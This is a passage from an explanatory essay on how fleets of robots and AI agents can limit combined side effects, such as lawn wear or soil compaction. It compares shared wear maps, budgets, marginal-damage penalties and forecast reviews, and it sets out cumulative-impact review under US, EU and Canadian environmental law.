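Mier tested the planner in simulations of 1,000 real fields, using the dimensions of a 7.8-tonne robot. Counting compaction when choosing a route reduced it by up to 30% on the headlands, but the route changed in only 66 fields, where compaction fell by an average of 3.6%. Averaged over all 1,000 fields, the reduction is about a quarter of one percent. It is probably this small partly because the robot has to drive along every row whichever route it takes.

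The routes that minimized compaction were also slightly shorter than the routes that were supposed to minimize length. Mier suggests that changing the costs helped the software escape poor solutions, so some of the improvement may come from a better search rather than from counting passes. The reductions are also calculations, since nobody drove the routes and measured the soil.

Unlike most impact measures, Soil2Cover adds up the impact of the whole fleet. When two robots tend alternating strips of different crops, the planner counts every pass over a stretch of headland, whichever robot makes it. With two robots and three rounds of work, the route changed in 130 fields instead of 66.

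### Four ways to limit a fleet's total

These methods suggest four designs for a fleet such as the delivery robots. The comparison is inferred from the damage curves, not from an experiment.

| Design | Information required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wear map in every agent's state | Location of each pass, wear per pass, rate of recovery | Robots may act on an outdated map |
| Fleet-wide budget | A safe total and a count of uses | There may be no safe total |
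| Price equal to marginal damage | Current wear, the damage curve, the value of the damage | It can block uses that are worthwhile together |
| Review at the expected number of runs | A forecast of runs, the damage curve, use by others | The forecast may be wrong |

With a shared wear map, the robot on the 200th crossing is in a different state from the robot on the first. A fleet could build the map from sensors or from its own logs, as a mine's base station could when it assigns trucks to different lines in a corridor. The lidar system that Montagnon and colleagues tested takes about a second to analyze a short stretch of ground, which they consider fast enough for slow farm machines. They plan to turn its measurements into a soil-health penalty for route planning.

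An outdated map could be worse than no map if it makes the robots confident that crossing is safe. Suppose the map shows 90 crossings in the morning and updates only at night. Each of the 20 robots concludes that one more crossing is safe and makes it, so the total reaches 110 by evening. The robots could avoid this by reserving crossings on the map before they set out, but they would still need a joint penalty for wear.

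A map also makes planning harder. If each lane has 101 possible levels of wear, four lanes add about 104 million possible combinations to the state. Recording only a few levels of wear would simplify planning, but it could hide the gradual change that the map is supposed to show.

Language-model agents could get similar information as feedback on their earlier actions. Besides the penalty on harmful favors, *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested two kinds of automatic feedback. When there were errors, one kind listed all the files that agents had edited in the last round, and the other identified the exact code that had broken the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep doing favors, but in safer ways. Exact feedback is impossible for a worn lawn, however, because no single crossing caused the damage.

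A budget requires less information. A dispatcher allows 99 crossings, then sends every robot along the pavement. The dispatcher needs a count of crossings and one point on the damage curve, but no map or estimate of the grass's value. The limit has to apply to the total, because a cap on each user, like arXiv's cap on each author, lets the total grow with the number of users. Three companies that each kept to 99 crossings could still make 297 between them.

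The dispatcher also has to decide which trips use the budget. Suppose crossing the lawn saves three minutes on half of the 200 trips and one minute on the other half. If robots cross first come, first served, 99 crossings save about 198 minutes. Reserving the crossings for the trips that save the most raises the total to 297 minutes.

Budgets work best when damage has a threshold. On the saturating curve $1-e^{-n/50}$, 99 crossings destroy 86% of the strip, so a limit of 99 would come far too late. The developer would do better to either ban crossings or allow unlimited crossings on one sacrificed strip. If the grass grows back, the budget should be a rate, such as five crossings a day for a lawn that can recover from five a day.

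Each crossing can carry a penalty equal to the damage it adds. This works well when each crossing adds more damage than the last. If $N$ robots do $N^2$ units of damage, the penalty rises from 1 for the first robot to 29 for the fifteenth and 31 for the sixteenth. If a crossing is worth 30, then only the first 15 robots cross, which is the best number for the fleet, and nobody has to calculate that number in advance. But the robots have to decide one after another, with the penalty rising each time.

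When damage saturates, the same rule can prevent worthwhile trips. On the logarithmic curve, the first robot to cross would incur a penalty of 0.69. If crossing is worth only 0.1, it doesn't cross, and neither does any robot after it, because the penalty shrinks only as more robots cross. Yet if 40 robots crossed, they would together gain 4.0 and do only 3.7 units of damage.

The penalty for damage also has to be in the same units as the reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that balancing a task against its side effects is difficult when the two have different units, and that the right balance depends on how much harm the users will tolerate. For a lawn, the people who would have to tolerate the harm may not be users.

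In a review, the developer compares the total damage from different policies before the fleet starts work. They forecast how many times the robots will run a policy, then estimate the damage from that many runs of it and of the alternatives. This works with any damage curve, including the saturating one, where the penalty fails. It can also reveal differences that do not exist in a single run, such as the one between zero and uniform wander.

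Reviews are probably easiest for language models. A developer can send the same request to a model 1,000 times and compare the answers, which is much quicker than measuring the damage from 1,000 crossings of a lawn. The developer should also vary the share of people who use the model, because the effect on variety can reverse as adoption grows.

The main risk is a bad forecast. In the earlier example, 200 passes damaged none of the four lanes, but 240 ruined them all. A company that wants approval also has a reason to forecast low, so it makes sense to combine a review with a budget. If a review approves a policy for 200 passes, the fleet should stop for a new review before it exceeds that number.

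### Reviews of combined effects in environmental law

Governments have required reviews of this kind for decades. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before they act. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who took them. Under this definition, such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time."

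This definition suits the lawn well because a review of one robot's route would have to include crossings by the other 19, by other companies' robots and by people. An impact measure with an inaction baseline subtracts all of those crossings.

The council dropped the definition in 2020. A later rule restored it, along with the definitions of direct and indirect effects, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. After an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) revoked all of the council's regulations under the act, effective April 11. The council said it might lack authority to issue rules binding other agencies. It finalized the removal in January 2026.

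Other decisions have narrowed the reviews. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. In February 2026, the Department of the Interior removed its own requirement to analyze direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The department now publishes its policies in a handbook.

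In early December 2026, Congress passed a bill to speed up permits and sent it to the president, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). The *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), an amendment proposed in the Senate, describes the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 as a procedure for considering "reasonably foreseeable" effects that does not require any particular outcome. Under a purely procedural law, an agency could correctly predict that a route would ruin the lawn and approve the route anyway.

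European Union law is stricter for protected natural sites. Under the Habitats Directive of 1992, authorities must assess any plan or project that is likely to affect such a site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects." With limited exceptions, they may approve it only after establishing that it will not harm the site's integrity.

Small projects can escape review if the law exempts everything below a certain size. Ireland required environmental assessments for peat extraction only on areas of 50 hectares or more. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that such limits were unlawful if they ignored the combined effect of smaller projects. No peat project in Ireland had been assessed, although extraction was steadily destroying valuable bogs. A rule that exempted any robot with fewer than 20 crossings would have the same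 flaw, because it would exempt all 20 delivery robots.

A legal duty to assess combined effects does not guarantee a useful assessment. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig (2006) argued that Canadian assessments were not fulfilling their promise. The law tied the assessments to individual projects, and they focused on getting those projects approved instead of keeping the environment healthy. Analysts often did not know at what point an ecosystem would suffer serious damage and dealt poorly with projects that others might build later. Duinker and Greig recommended studying effects on whole regions.

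A company that reviewed only its own fleet would have similar difficulties. Suppose a street carries 1,000 vehicles a day and a new robotaxi fleet would add 20. The company decides that a 2% increase is insignificant, and every later company reasons the same way. Once 25 such fleets have arrived, traffic has grown by half, but the last company can truthfully report that it added only 1.4%. A city could prevent this by setting a limit for the street and dividing it among the fleets, but it would need each company's route data and the authority to enforce the limit.
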